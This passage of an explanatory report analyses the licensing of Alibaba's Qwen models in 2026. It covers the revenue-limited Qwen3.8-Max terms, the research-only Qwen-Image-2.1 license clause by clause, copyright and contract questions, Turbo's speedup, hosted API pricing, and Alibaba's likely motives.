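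eWeek describes the two August releases as a sales strategy: developers start with the free 27-billion-parameter model, grow, move up to the large one and eventually have to pay. It concludes that any truly successful enterprise will end up paying Alibaba, which overstates the reach of the license. A retailer could earn $10 billion a year and use Qwen3.8-Max for its internal work without ever needing an agreement.

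### Arguments against it

Restrictions may drive developers to other models. Willison argued this in April 2025 about Meta's Llama models, whose license he thought was "just limiting enough" to make people choose something else now that good alternatives existed, among which he listed Qwen. By August 2026 Qwen3.8-Max had strong competition too. The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and The Batch gives both it and Kimi K3 a score of 60 on the index where Qwen3.8-Max scored 58. Forkast expects growing companies to have to choose between Alibaba's terms and a different model.

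Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives, according to eWeek. The Next Web argues that Chinese labs have spread their models around the world by releasing them openly while leading US labs kept their best systems closed, and that charging heavy users could weaken this advantage. It also expects many developers to accept the change, because small teams keep free access and large enterprises are used to paying for software.

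Early reactions fit both views. On the page for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, users asked why the model didn't have an Apache 2.0 license. In a thread about the Max weights on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter summarized the license without complaint. Others were annoyed about the missing image support and the shorter input limit, and one told Qwen that it was "not a good time to hobble your releases". If Alibaba lost developers' trust over this release, the withheld features seem to have done more damage than the revenue limit.

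Another objection concerns the word "open". K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are both open-weight, but neither is open source, because their licenses restrict certain kinds of business. The Next Web argues that the line between open source and a commercial product blurs when the biggest users have to sign a contract. One user on the Kimi K3 page denied that K3 was even open-weight, calling it "a licensable model". Willison credited Moonshot with consistently using the term "open weight". According to eWeek, Alibaba describes Qwen as the world's most downloaded "open-source" model family, a label that fits the 27-billion-parameter model but not Qwen3.8-Max.

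Custom licenses are also harder to follow. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether the Kimi K2 license's requirement to display the model's name applies when a company uses Kimi to clean a dataset and trains its own model on the result. Duan also asked how to count monthly users when the license allows sublicensing, and warned that the growing number of modified open-source licenses was creating a "quagmire of legal noncompliance". A company that uses five models with five different revenue limits has to track each limit, while five models under Apache 2.0 all have the same terms.

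Finally, a contract can expose the developer and its customers to government restrictions. Interconnected made this argument about Moonshot while US officials were debating how to discourage use of Chinese open-weight models. When American hosts could simply download the weights, they had no dealings with the company that made them. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban such use, since a download could count as an exempt transfer of information.

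A host that signs an agreement and shares its revenue is clearly doing business with a Chinese company. The Commerce Department could try to block the transaction on national security grounds, or the government could put the developer on a sanctions list. Interconnected summed this up as "With revenue comes regulability." The same reasoning would apply to an American host that needs a license for Qwen3.8-Max. It would not apply to a host below the $50 million limit, which can use the weights without signing anything with Alibaba.

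## What the Qwen-Image-2.1 license permits and forbids

Any commercial user of Qwen-Image-2.1, from a freelancer to a bank, needs a separate license from Alibaba, whereas most businesses can use Qwen3.8-Max for free. Without that license, people may use Qwen-Image-2.1 only for research or evaluation, which is narrower than what most people mean by "non-commercial" use.

The 2.1 license is a reworded version of the Qwen Research License Agreement that Qwen published with Qwen2.5-3B in September 2024. Cornelißen quotes section 2 of the new text, which grants permission to use the model and bans commercial use. The other clauses below come from the 2024 agreement. Alibaba may have reworded some of them for 2.1, as it did section 2, so a business should check the license file in the model's repository before relying on them.

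| Subject | Term | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Use, copying, distribution and modification for non-commercial purposes | 2.1 license |
| Commercial use | Needs a separate license, on request by email to Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory | 2.1 license |
| Meaning of "non-commercial" | Research or evaluation only | 2024 license; Cornelißen summarizes 2.1 the same way |
| Redistribution | Pass on the agreement, mark changed files, keep the copyright notice | 2024 license |
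| Models trained on outputs | Credit Qwen if other people can obtain or use the model | 2024 license |
| Ownership of derivatives | The user owns them, on condition of following the agreement | 2024 license |
| Claims by outsiders | The user defends Alibaba and covers its losses | 2024 license |
| Termination | Alibaba may end the agreement after a breach; the user must then delete the model | 2024 license |
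| Disputes | Chinese law, courts of Hangzhou | 2024 license |

### The permission and the commercial ban

Section 2 of the 2024 agreement gives each user a free, worldwide license to use, copy, distribute, modify and make derivatives of the model "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY". The 2.1 license keeps that phrase. The 2024 license covers all the intellectual property that Alibaba Cloud owns in the model, so a researcher can also use any Alibaba patents on it, even though the agreement has no separate patent section like the one in Apache 2.0.

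In other respects the permission is weaker than the one in Apache 2.0. It is non-transferable, so a company that buys a startup's assets cannot take over the startup's license and has to accept the agreement itself. It also omits the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable", although the 2024 text lets Alibaba end the agreement only if the user breaks a term.

The wording has changed in the clause on commercial use. The 2024 version required anyone "commercially using the Materials" to request a license, which, read on its own, left some doubt about whether a business could start work while it waited for a reply. The new sentence, "You shall not use the Materials for any commercial purpose", applies until the business has obtained a separate license. The limited permission in the 2024 license already ruled out commercial use, but the new wording adds an explicit promise by the user, which could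 make it easier for Alibaba to argue that a business broke a contract.

The ban depends on the purpose of use, so a business can break it without selling the images it generates. A shoe shop that generates a banner for its website earns nothing from the banner itself, but it made the banner to sell shoes. The quoted clause has no minimum revenue and no exception for small firms.

In the agreement, "Materials" means the weights, the code for running and training the model, and the documentation that Alibaba supplies. The 2024 text describes these as large language models and related software. If Alibaba left that definition unchanged, a user might argue that it doesn't cover an image generator. The argument would help the user little, because without the agreement they would have no permission from Alibaba.

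### What counts as research or evaluation

The 2024 agreement defines "Non-Commercial" as "for research or evaluation purposes only" but doesn't define research or evaluation. Companies can be parties to the agreement, and the definition isn't limited to universities or to work that leads to a publication, so an engineer at a camera maker may study how the model handles shadows.

People usually call a use non-commercial if nobody makes money from it, such as making a poster for a school play, a wedding invitation or a birthday picture for a friend. None of these is research. Someone's first few images might count as evaluation, while they are still finding out what the model can do, but that becomes harder to claim after they have made dozens.

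The license arguably covers such hobbyists anyway. The new sentence in section 2 bans only commercial purposes, and making a birthday picture isn't commercial, so the license neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids it. Chinese law governs the 2024 agreement, and it favors the hobbyist if the text is ambiguous. Under Article 498 of China's Civil Code, a court that finds two possible readings of a standard term must choose the one less favorable to the party that supplied it. China's Copyright Law also allows people to use a published work for their own study, research or enjoyment, but it is uncertain whether this exception extends to a model's weights.

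The wording of the 2024 text better supports the case against allowing hobby use. A definition in a contract normally overrides the everyday meaning of the word, and this one ends with "only". Section 9 also requires users to request a separate license for any use "not expressly agreed to" in the agreement, so a hobbyist can't rely on the lack of a specific ban. If Alibaba kept both clauses for 2.1, a strict reading excludes pictures made purely for fun.

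Other developers' licenses cover hobbyists explicitly. A 2026 license from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, included in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalog, restricts commercial use but allows anyone free personal use, such as running the model at home to write code, build applications or experiment. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, which covers a competing image model, permits "non-commercial and non-production use" and counts hobby projects as non-commercial.

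The narrow definition also affects businesses that never show the results to customers. Unlike the Qwen3.8-Max license, the 2024 research license has no exemption for internal use. An architecture firm that uses Qwen-Image-2.1 every week to illustrate internal presentations is no longer evaluating the model but using it to run the business, even though it doesn't sell the pictures.

### Sharing copies and derivatives

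Section 3 of the 2024 agreement allows users to distribute the model or a derivative of it, under conditions that resemble those of Apache 2.0. Distributors must keep a copyright notice, which in 2024 named Alibaba Cloud as the owner. The required notice may now name a different company, since requests for commercial licenses go to Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory, so distributors should copy it from the 2.1 file.

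Section 3 also sets conditions for making the model available "as part of a product or service", such as including the notices. Section 2 still limits the purposes for which a user may distribute anything, so including the notices does not allow a company to build the model into a paid app. A university could put a free demonstration online so that other researchers can test the model, but a company could not charge for the same demonstration.

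*Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, a set of compressed files by abenzerps for the faster Turbo version, keeps the research label, as Unsloth's files do. The label alone doesn't satisfy section 3, which requires a copy of the agreement. But it does warn people who never visit Alibaba's page. There may be many of them, since the abenzerps page had about 5,660 likes, compared with 496 on Qwen's own Turbo page.

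Under section 5 of the 2024 text, people who alter the model own their changes as long as they follow the agreement, and they may offer those changes on different terms. For example, a researcher who trains the model on old maps could let anyone use those changes commercially, but a map publisher would still need Alibaba's permission for the rest of the model.

The agreement doesn't specify who owns the changes if the user breaks its terms. Alibaba claims ownership only of derivatives made by or for it, so the changes don't obviously pass to Alibaba. The user might have no enforceable right in them. US copyright law, for instance, doesn't protect the parts of a derivative work that use the original unlawfully.

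Different rules apply to a separate model trained on pictures from Qwen-Image-2.1. Suppose a laboratory generates street scenes, uses them to train a program that recognizes traffic signs, and publishes the program. Under section 4 of the 2024 license, the laboratory must credit Qwen in the documentation. The program contains none of Qwen's weights, so it probably isn't a derivative covered by the research license. The laboratory must still have had a research purpose when it generated the pictures. A carmaker that did the same to improve a product it sells would be using Qwen-Image-2.1 commercially.

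### Rights in the generated images

The 2024 agreement doesn't assign ownership of generated pictures to users or to Alibaba. It mentions them only in the credit requirement, a clause on lawsuits and the disclaimer of warranties. Each names them separately from the Materials, which suggests that they aren't part of the Materials and that the limits on using the model don't automatically apply to them.

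This distinction helps the person who receives a picture more than the person who makes it. A designer who runs the model to generate a picture for a paying client is making commercial use of the Materials. The client who then prints the picture never uses the model and didn't accept the agreement, so Alibaba would have little basis in it for a claim against the client.

A picture that someone makes for a permitted purpose and later sells is harder to judge. A magazine might generate 200 illustrations to compare Qwen-Image-2.1 with the image service it pays for, decide against the model, and a month later want one of the illustrations for a cover. The magazine was evaluating the model when it generated the picture, and no clause in the 2024 text forbids using the picture later. Alibaba could reply that the magazine was making illustrations for publication all along, which would be more convincing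 the more test pictures the magazine printed.

Black Forest Labs settled this question in its license for FLUX.1 [dev]. The company claims no ownership of the outputs and lets people use them commercially, but restricts their use to train competing models. Permission to use the outputs commercially doesn't include permission to run the model in a business.

Alibaba's license can't determine whether a generated picture has copyright. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in a portrait he had made with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgment. The US Copyright Office was stricter in January 2025, concluding that prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of the result. A designer with a commercial license for Qwen-Image-2.1 could therefore be allowed to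 sell a picture in the United States but have no right to stop others from copying it.

### Legal risks for users

Under section 6 of the 2024 agreement, users must "defend, indemnify and hold harmless" Alibaba against any outsider's claim related to their use or distribution of the model. If a photographer sued both Alibaba and a student over a picture the student had made with the model and published, because it closely resembled the photographer's work, the student would have to pay for Alibaba's defense and any damages it owed.

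The duty has no upper limit, and it applies even if the student did nothing wrong and the resemblance came from a photograph that Alibaba used in training. Alibaba doesn't promise that the model is free of infringing material, and it excludes its own liability for any damage the model causes. Apache 2.0 also disclaims warranties, but it doesn't make ordinary users pay for the developer's legal defense. Redistributors take on that duty only if they offer recipients a warranty or similar commitment of their own.

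As under Alibaba's earlier licenses, users automatically lose the right to use the model if they sue anyone for infringement over the model or its output. For example, an illustrator who had used the model would lose that right if she sued an advertising agency over a Qwen-generated picture that copied one of her drawings.

Other breaches end the agreement only if Alibaba chooses to terminate it. The license doesn't require Alibaba to warn the user or allow time to correct the mistake, so Alibaba could in principle terminate over a forgotten copyright notice. The user would then have to delete the model and any derivative that contains Qwen's weights, but could probably keep pictures made with it, since they aren't Materials. The user's duty to cover Alibaba's losses continues after termination.

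Only the courts of Hangzhou can hear disputes, so a small design firm in Lisbon that wanted a court to decide whether its project counted as evaluation would need a lawyer in China and would probably spend more on the case than the project was worth. In practice, such firms have to ask Alibaba or avoid the model. They can't protect themselves by emailing Alibaba their own interpretation and taking silence as consent, because under section 9, users' terms don't bind Alibaba unless it expressly agrees.

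### The encoder, the decoder and the code

Some of the models that make up Qwen-Image-2.1 may be available on less restrictive terms. The generator needs the Qwen3-VL encoder and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which converts the generator's compressed output into a full picture. Unsloth notes that its compressed file contains only the generator, so users have to obtain the encoder and VAE separately.

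Qwen released Qwen3-VL-8B separately in 2025 under Apache 2.0, so businesses may use that release commercially, for example to describe photographs or read invoices. If the encoder supplied with Qwen-Image-2.1 has exactly the same weights, businesses already have a commercial license for them. If Alibaba trained the encoder further for Qwen-Image-2.1, the altered weights could carry the research license. Similarly, any part of the VAE that Alibaba reused unchanged from the first Qwen-Image is still available under Apache 2.0, but any part trained for 2.1 is not.

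The code is mostly free for commercial use. Qwen's instructions for the Turbo version use Diffusers, a Hugging Face software library licensed under Apache 2.0. But that license doesn't cover the weights the library downloads.

### Six cases

The answers below assume that Alibaba kept the 2024 definition of "non-commercial" and that the user has no separate license.

| Case | Does the license allow it? | Clear or unclear |
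|---|---|---|
| A university study | Yes | Clear |
| A company's internal trial | Yes, as long as it remains a trial | Clear |
| A hobbyist's pictures | Not on a strict reading | Unclear |
| A freelancer who makes images to sell | No | Clear |
| A free LoRA | Yes for research, doubtful for other purposes | Unclear |
| A paid hosting service | No | Clear |

A psychology department could generate 500 faces with the model and ask volunteers which ones look real. This is research, and the department may print the faces in its paper. If it also publishes a modified version of the model, it must include the agreement and credit Qwen. The university's lawyers may object to other clauses, since many public universities in the United States can't legally promise to cover another party's losses without limit. It is less clear whether the study is allowed if a cosmetics company pays for it and plans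 to use the results in a product, because the work then has both research and commercial purposes.

For an internal trial, a furniture retailer could have three designers spend a month recreating last year's catalog with Qwen-Image-2.1, then compare the cost and quality with those of photography. The retailer hopes to make money eventually, but the definition expressly includes evaluation and doesn't exclude companies. The trial ends when the retailer puts a picture in the new catalog. A "trial" that has no end date and supplies the marketing team with pictures every week would also be hard to defend. A careful company would write down what it is testing and keep the results apart from its production files.

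A hobbyist who makes fantasy landscapes on a gaming computer and posts them on a forum faces the difficulty described above, because the pictures aren't commercial but may not be research or evaluation either. If the hobbyist sold prints, or ran the pictures on a video channel that earned advertising revenue, the purpose would clearly be at least partly commercial. The hobbyist could still use the first Qwen-Image to make landscapes and sell as many prints of them as they liked.

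A freelance illustrator who charges $300 for a book cover made with Qwen-Image-2.1 uses the model commercially, even if the computer work takes ten minutes and the illustrator repaints half the picture by hand. Cornelißen also reads the license as ruling out anything that earns money. The license has no clause on outputs, but that doesn't help the illustrator, because the breach happens when the illustrator runs the model. A contract with the publisher could add to the problem, since publishers often require illustrators to confirm that they had all the rights they needed, and this illustrator couldn't truthfully do so.

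Whether a free LoRA legally counts as a derivative of the model is open to argument, because the file contains no copy of Alibaba's weights. During training, the original weights stay fixed, and the LoRA learns a correction to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, a typical LoRA stores two narrow blocks, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplied together, they give a correction for every weight in the original block, but they contain only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

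However, the LoRA's creator needed a permitted purpose to use the model for training. A student who publishes a LoRA to show that a new training method works is doing research. Someone who makes one because they like watercolors is in the same uncertain position as the hobbyist. Giving the LoRA away for free doesn't make the purpose research. If a website pays the creator each time someone uses the LoRA, the purpose becomes commercial. People who download it still need their own right to use Qwen-Image-2.1, so a free LoRA doesn't give an advertising agency any commercial rights.

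A company that charges two cents per picture through a hosted API needs a separate license from its first customer onward. Keeping the weights on its own server doesn't exempt it, because the research license, unlike Apache 2.0, limits use as well as distribution. By contrast, if a doctoral student rents a graphics processor by the hour and installs the model on it, the student runs the model for research, and the rental company only supplies the hardware. The distinction is less clear if the rental company preinstalls Qwen-Image-2.1 and advertises it.

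### Copyright in the weights

If a business ignored these limits, Alibaba could try to sue it for copyright infringement, breach of contract or both. A copyright claim would cover more people because, unlike a contract claim, it doesn't require the user to have accepted the license. Alibaba could use it to sue a designer who got the weights from a friend and never saw the terms.

Courts have enforced free licenses through copyright before. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied free software for model railroads without giving the credit the software's license required. A US appeals court held that the credit requirement was a condition of the permission, so a company that ignored it could be liable for copyright infringement. Section 3 of the 2024 Qwen license similarly permits distribution "provided that" the user meets its conditions. But the railroad software was code that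 people had written, and nobody disputed that copyright covered it.

The main argument against copyright in weights is that no person chose them. Alibaba's engineers designed the model's structure, selected its training pictures and set the training procedure. A computer then repeatedly adjusted the 7 billion weights to reduce the model's errors. The engineers couldn't have predicted any of their final values, and a second run from a different random starting point would have produced different ones. US copyright law requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that an AI system had made on its own.

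Supporters of copyright protection compare training to compiling, which turns a programmer's code into a file a computer can run. Copyright covers the compiled file even though a machine writes it. The comparison is imperfect because a compiled file preserves the programmer's expression, whereas training extracts patterns from millions of pictures that mostly belong to other people. Engineers' choices about the data might still support a claim to the weights as a whole, just as an editor can own the selection of poems in an anthology.

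Alibaba could also sue in China under unfair competition law, which protects the investment behind a product even if copyright may not. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court relied on that law when it ruled for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, against a company whose photo app used a model with much the same structure and parameters as Douyin's comic-style filter. Alibaba could make a similar argument against a hosting company that sold Qwen-Image-2.1 in competition with Alibaba's own paid service. The argument would work less well against a hobbyist or an illustrator, who doesn't compete with Alibaba. Alibaba's case would also differ from Douyin's because Alibaba published its weights and invited people to copy them.

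### Contract by download

Under the 2024 agreement, anyone who clicks to agree, or who uses or distributes any part of the model, has accepted the terms. Qwen's instructions for running the Turbo version, which carries the same research license, are a few lines of code that download the weights automatically, with no step for accepting the terms. The license name appears near the top of the page, but someone who copies the code from a tutorial may never visit it.

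American courts have refused to enforce terms that users had no good reason to notice. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded a free program by clicking a button, and they would have had to scroll down the page to find the license terms. The court held that they hadn't agreed to them. Alibaba is in a somewhat better position than Netscape was, because Hugging Face displays the license label prominently and developers generally know that models come with licenses.

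Under Article 496 of China's Civil Code, a company that supplies standard contract terms must take reasonable steps to draw attention to those that matter greatly to the other side, such as limits on its own liability. If it doesn't, and the other side therefore fails to notice or understand a term, that side can argue that the term isn't part of the contract. The duty to cover Alibaba's losses is an obvious candidate for this argument, since it appears near the end of the 2024 text and exposes students to unlimited costs.

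Businesses would find it harder to deny that they had agreed to the license. A company whose lawyers reviewed it, or that asked Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory for commercial rights, knew about the restriction before it used the model. A hosting company that advertises Qwen-Image-2.1 by name would also struggle to claim that it had missed the terms on the model's page.

Even with a good legal claim, Alibaba has to find the breach. Hosting services are easy to find because they need publicity to attract customers. A book cover doesn't show which model produced it, especially after an illustrator has edited it, and Alibaba has little reason to pursue a $300 job across borders. If it won in Hangzhou, it would usually have to ask a court in the illustrator's country to recognize the judgment before collecting any money.

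Alibaba could send copyright complaints to websites that host copies of Qwen-Image-2.1 with a false license, which is faster than suing. In March 2023 Meta used a US copyright procedure to make GitHub, a site where programmers share code, take down a project that helped people download leaked weights of its LLaMA language model. GitHub acted without a court ruling on whether copyright covered the weights. Similar complaints from Alibaba would not remove copies already on people's computers.

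### How often people follow model licenses

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 paper by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descended from one another. It found that derivatives tended to have more permissive licenses than the models they came from, often in violation of the original terms. A developer can cause this by choosing "apache-2.0" from a menu when uploading a modified model.

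In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and colleagues followed models further, into finished software, examining 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's permissive license dropped restrictions in the model's license. Someone who read only the application's license could then use the model commercially without knowing that its original license forbade it.

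Mislabeling doesn't give users rights that Alibaba never granted. If a developer published a modified Qwen-Image-2.1 as Apache 2.0, a design studio that relied on the label would have no permission from Alibaba, though it could argue that it never agreed to the research license. The copies from Unsloth and abenzerps avoid this problem by keeping the correct label. Both studies compared published licenses, so their figures don't include private breaches, such as a freelancer using the correctly labeled model for paid work.

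## The Turbo release and the routes to commercial use, October 2026

Alibaba released a faster version of the model, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, on 9 October 2026, nineteen days after the original. It has the same 7-billion-parameter design, and Alibaba published its weights under the same research license. Alibaba also began selling access to Turbo and a version called Pro through hosted APIs.

Reports differ slightly on the timing. In *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo* (2026), gen-ai.news already mentioned a hosted option on 9 October. *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, dates the official launch of the Pro and Turbo APIs to 11 October. The DoNews report mentions published weights only for Turbo and doesn't explain how Pro differs from the downloadable model.

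### Eight steps instead of forty

This kind of image model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. In each denoising step, the model, guided by the user's text, estimates how much of the current image is noise and removes some of it. The base model takes 40 steps by default, and Turbo takes 8.

Every step runs the full generator on a graphics processor. With a fifth of the steps, the same processor can make nearly five times as many pictures in an hour, which lowers the cost of each one. The gain is not the full five times because the encoder and the VAE still run for every picture.

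Some models run the generator twice per step, once with the user's text and once without it, and use the difference to make the picture follow the text more closely. According to the model card for *Qwen-Image Full Distillation Accelerated Model*, a faster version of the first Qwen-Image, the original needs 80 runs for 40 steps. The faster version takes 15 steps with one run each and is about five times as fast. If the 2.1 base model also runs the generator twice per step and Turbo only once, Turbo would cut the number of runs from 80 to 8.

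According to gen-ai.news, Qwen made Turbo through step distillation, which trains a "student" model to produce in a few steps what a "teacher" model produces in many. For the accelerated Qwen-Image, the developers trained the student on 16,000 pictures from the original model. They warn that using even fewer steps may lower the quality.

The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4* describes a larger reduction in generation steps than Turbo's, but Alibaba never published the weights of that earlier model. With Turbo, people outside the company could run a fast model of this generation themselves.

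gen-ai.news expects the extra speed to matter most in interactive editors, where a user waits for each change to appear. Many such editors are commercial products, which the research license excludes.

### Requesting a commercial license

A business that wants to run Qwen-Image-2.1 or Turbo on its own machines must first email Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory, the Alibaba unit named in the license, and get its agreement. Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a price, a standard contract or a deadline for replies. When the user radames asked on Hugging Face how to request a commercial license for an earlier Qwen model, no answer appeared in the discussion.

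The business would therefore have to negotiate most of the terms. If it wants both models, its request should name both, since permission for Qwen-Image-2.1 might not extend to Turbo. The business should also ask whether it may train the model further, let contractors run it, or offer it to its own customers. Alibaba could charge a flat fee, a fee per image or a share of revenue. While the business waits, it can still evaluate the model under the research license.

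The main attraction of this route is its cheap hardware. At Martindale's figure of less than 30 seconds per picture on a high-end gaming card, 100,000 pictures would take at most 833 hours of computing, or about $420 at an assumed rental price of $0.50 an hour. If Turbo takes a fifth of the time, it would need about 167 hours and cost about $83. These estimates leave out storage, staff and idle time, but they suggest the license fee could easily be the largest part of the bill.

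### Alibaba's hosted API

Alibaba's terms of service, not the research license, govern use of the hosted API. 杨 reports that Alibaba offers the service for design, e-commerce and content creation, and that developers can build it into their own products without installing a model. Turbo can generate and edit images at 2K resolution, roughly 2,000 pixels on a side.

A business can start without negotiating. It opens an account, gets an API key that identifies it to the service, and sends requests from its own software. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* states that, by default, customers pay for what they use.

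The launch report gives no price for Pro or Turbo, so a business can only estimate the cost from Alibaba's prices for similar models. QwenCloud's *Z-Image-Turbo* lists $0.015 per image for a 6-billion-parameter Alibaba model that also takes eight steps. A faster version of *Qwen-Image-2.0* costs 0.2 yuan per image. Alibaba Cloud charges 0.5 yuan for Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro in Beijing and about 0.55 yuan in Singapore. QwenCloud's *Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro* (2026) lists two prices, depending on resolution.

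The table shows what 100,000 images a month would cost at those prices, with an assumed exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar.

| Hosted model | Price per image | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo, standard mode | $0.015 | $1,500 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, faster version | 0.2 yuan | 20,000 yuan (about $2,900) |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, Beijing | 0.5 yuan | 50,000 yuan (about $7,100) |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, Singapore | 0.55 yuan | 55,000 yuan (about $7,900) |
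| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, 1K images | $0.04 | $4,000 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, 2K images | $0.075 | $7,500 |

If Alibaba prices the new models like the models most closely related to them, generating 100,000 images a month would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,900 with Turbo and $4,000 to $7,900 with Pro. Editing can cost more than generating from text alone. QwenCloud charges $0.003 for each input image sent to Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, so 100,000 edits with one input image each would add $300.

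Rate limits may matter as much as the price. Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro has a listed limit of one request per minute, which allows at most 43,200 requests in a 30-day month. At one image per request, a business that needs 100,000 images in a month would have to ask for a higher limit. The faster version of Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts 120 requests per minute and could generate them in about 14 hours.

Alibaba halves the price of some language models for customers who submit work in batches and can wait for the results. Alibaba Cloud lists batch processing as unsupported for Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, so a shop that updates its catalog overnight can't get that discount.

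### Hosts with an agreement

A business can also buy access from another hosting company if that company has its own agreement with Alibaba. Customers pay for the results under the host's terms.

This arrangement already exists for at least one of Alibaba's closed models. ModelsLab's *Qwen Image 2.0 Pro Text To Image* (2026) lists Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro at $0.075 per image, with no minimum commitment. 100,000 images would cost $7,500, about what Alibaba charges. ModelsLab presumably relays requests to Alibaba or has a private agreement with it.

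Customers have to be more careful with Qwen-Image-2.1, because a host can download the weights and list the model in its catalog without permission to sell access. If the host has no license, a complaint from Alibaba could shut down the service in the middle of a project. A cautious customer would ask the host for written confirmation that it has a license for the exact version the customer plans to use, and for a promise to cover the customer's losses if that turns out to be wrong.

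### Staying with an Apache 2.0 model

The remaining route is to keep using an earlier Qwen image model, which requires no fee or agreement. A business can run the model itself or choose among hosts that compete on price. SiliconFlow lists Qwen-Image, the first model, at $0.02 per image, or $2,000 for 100,000. Its service doesn't accept input images or LoRAs, so a business that needs either would have to use another host or its own hardware.

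The older models also have fast versions. Qwen-Image-Lightning is a LoRA that lets the first Qwen-Image produce a picture in eight steps, as many as Turbo. Runware's *Qwen‑Image-Lightning 8 Steps V1.1* marks it as suitable for commercial use. ComfyUI Wiki's *Nvidia Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026) describes a version from Nvidia that needs only four steps and replaces the original generator without changing the rest of the system. Nvidia may have licensed its changes under its own terms, so a business should check the license on those files too.

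Four steps with Nvidia's version take more computing than eight with Turbo, because the older generator is almost three times as large. Multiplying the number of steps by the number of parameters in billions gives a rough score of 82 for Nvidia's version, 56 for Turbo and 280 for the 2.1 base model. This score leaves out how strongly each model compresses pictures, which also affects the computing needed. Even so, a business that mainly wants speed can get most of the speedup without Turbo, though it needs more memory for the older generator.

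Z-Image-Turbo is another option for businesses that only generate pictures from text. It is smaller than Qwen-Image-2.1, and Alibaba released its weights under Apache 2.0 in 2025. None of these models comes with the legal protection that some American services, such as Adobe and OpenAI, offer. VentureBeat noted when the first Qwen-Image came out that both companies help customers who face copyright lawsuits.

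### Why Alibaba may have changed the license

Alibaba doesn't appear to have explained why it stopped using Apache 2.0 for its Qwen image models, so any account of its motive is an inference from what it released and sold. Two days after the release of Qwen-Image-2.1, Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* described the company's plans for chips, cloud computing, models and AI agents. The plans show that Alibaba wants to sell more than models, but they are only indirect evidence about the image license.

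One plausible explanation is that the license steers commercial users to Alibaba's paid service. The timing fits this explanation, since the APIs opened three weeks after the restricted weights came out. Alibaba also promoted the APIs to the kinds of business that the research license excludes. A studio can use the free weights as a trial, testing Turbo on its own computer. If it then wants to use the pictures in paid work, the API is the simplest way to get permission.

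The model's low running costs also support this explanation. If the estimate of $83 for 100,000 Turbo images is roughly right, a business with free rights to the weights would have little financial reason to pay $1,500 or more for the API. Competing hosts would have the same low costs and could undercut Alibaba.

Alibaba's prices are consistent with this reasoning. Its cheapest model in the table is Z-Image-Turbo, which any host may offer, while the models with unpublished weights cost more. But Z-Image-Turbo is also small and has fewer features, so Alibaba might have priced it low anyway.

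A broader move toward paid access would strengthen the case, but the evidence for one is mixed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported on 16 November that customers could buy access to Alibaba's new flagship language model but couldn't download it. Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with public weights, so Alibaba was returning to its usual practice. In August, a month before the image release, Alibaba had put Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. As eWeek notes, that model can run on consumer hardware too, so Alibaba doesn't restrict every model that customers could easily run themselves.

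A wish to stop rival hosts also doesn't fully explain the breadth of the ban. To stop them, Alibaba could have reused its August approach and required a license from companies that sell access to the model. The research license also excludes freelancers, who would bring in little money. An illustrator who makes 200 pictures a month would pay $3 a month at Z-Image-Turbo's price. Alibaba may have wanted that business too, or it may have adapted the license it already had for Qwen2.5-3B.

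Alibaba may also want to sell licenses for the weights. In the license text, it invites businesses to request one, which would make little sense if it wanted every commercial user on its API. Large customers that can't send confidential pictures to an outside service might pay well to run the model in-house. The price would help distinguish the two explanations. A fee far above the cost of the API would push most businesses toward the hosted service, while a low fee would suggest that Alibaba mainly wants some income from commercial use, wherever the model runs.

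Alibaba is less likely to have changed the license out of concern for the rights of people whose pictures it used in training. A company with that concern might limit a model to research, but it would be unlikely to sell commercial access to the same generation of models three weeks later.

What Alibaba would have done otherwise also matters. The new license takes away commercial rights that came with Qwen-Image-2512, but it gives researchers access to weights, which they didn't get with Qwen-Image-2.0 and 3.0 because Alibaba offered those only as hosted services. If Alibaba was choosing between research-only weights and no weights, businesses would have had to pay for access either way, and the license mainly let Alibaba share the model with researchers without giving up those sales.

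## How the press, developers and hosting companies responded

Some news outlets mentioned the license and others did not. Developers published compressed copies of Qwen-Image-2.1 within two days and of Turbo within a month, and kept the research label on both. Several hosting companies offer the older Apache 2.0 image models to businesses, but it is unclear whether any company other than Alibaba has sold access to Qwen-Image-2.1.

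### Press coverage

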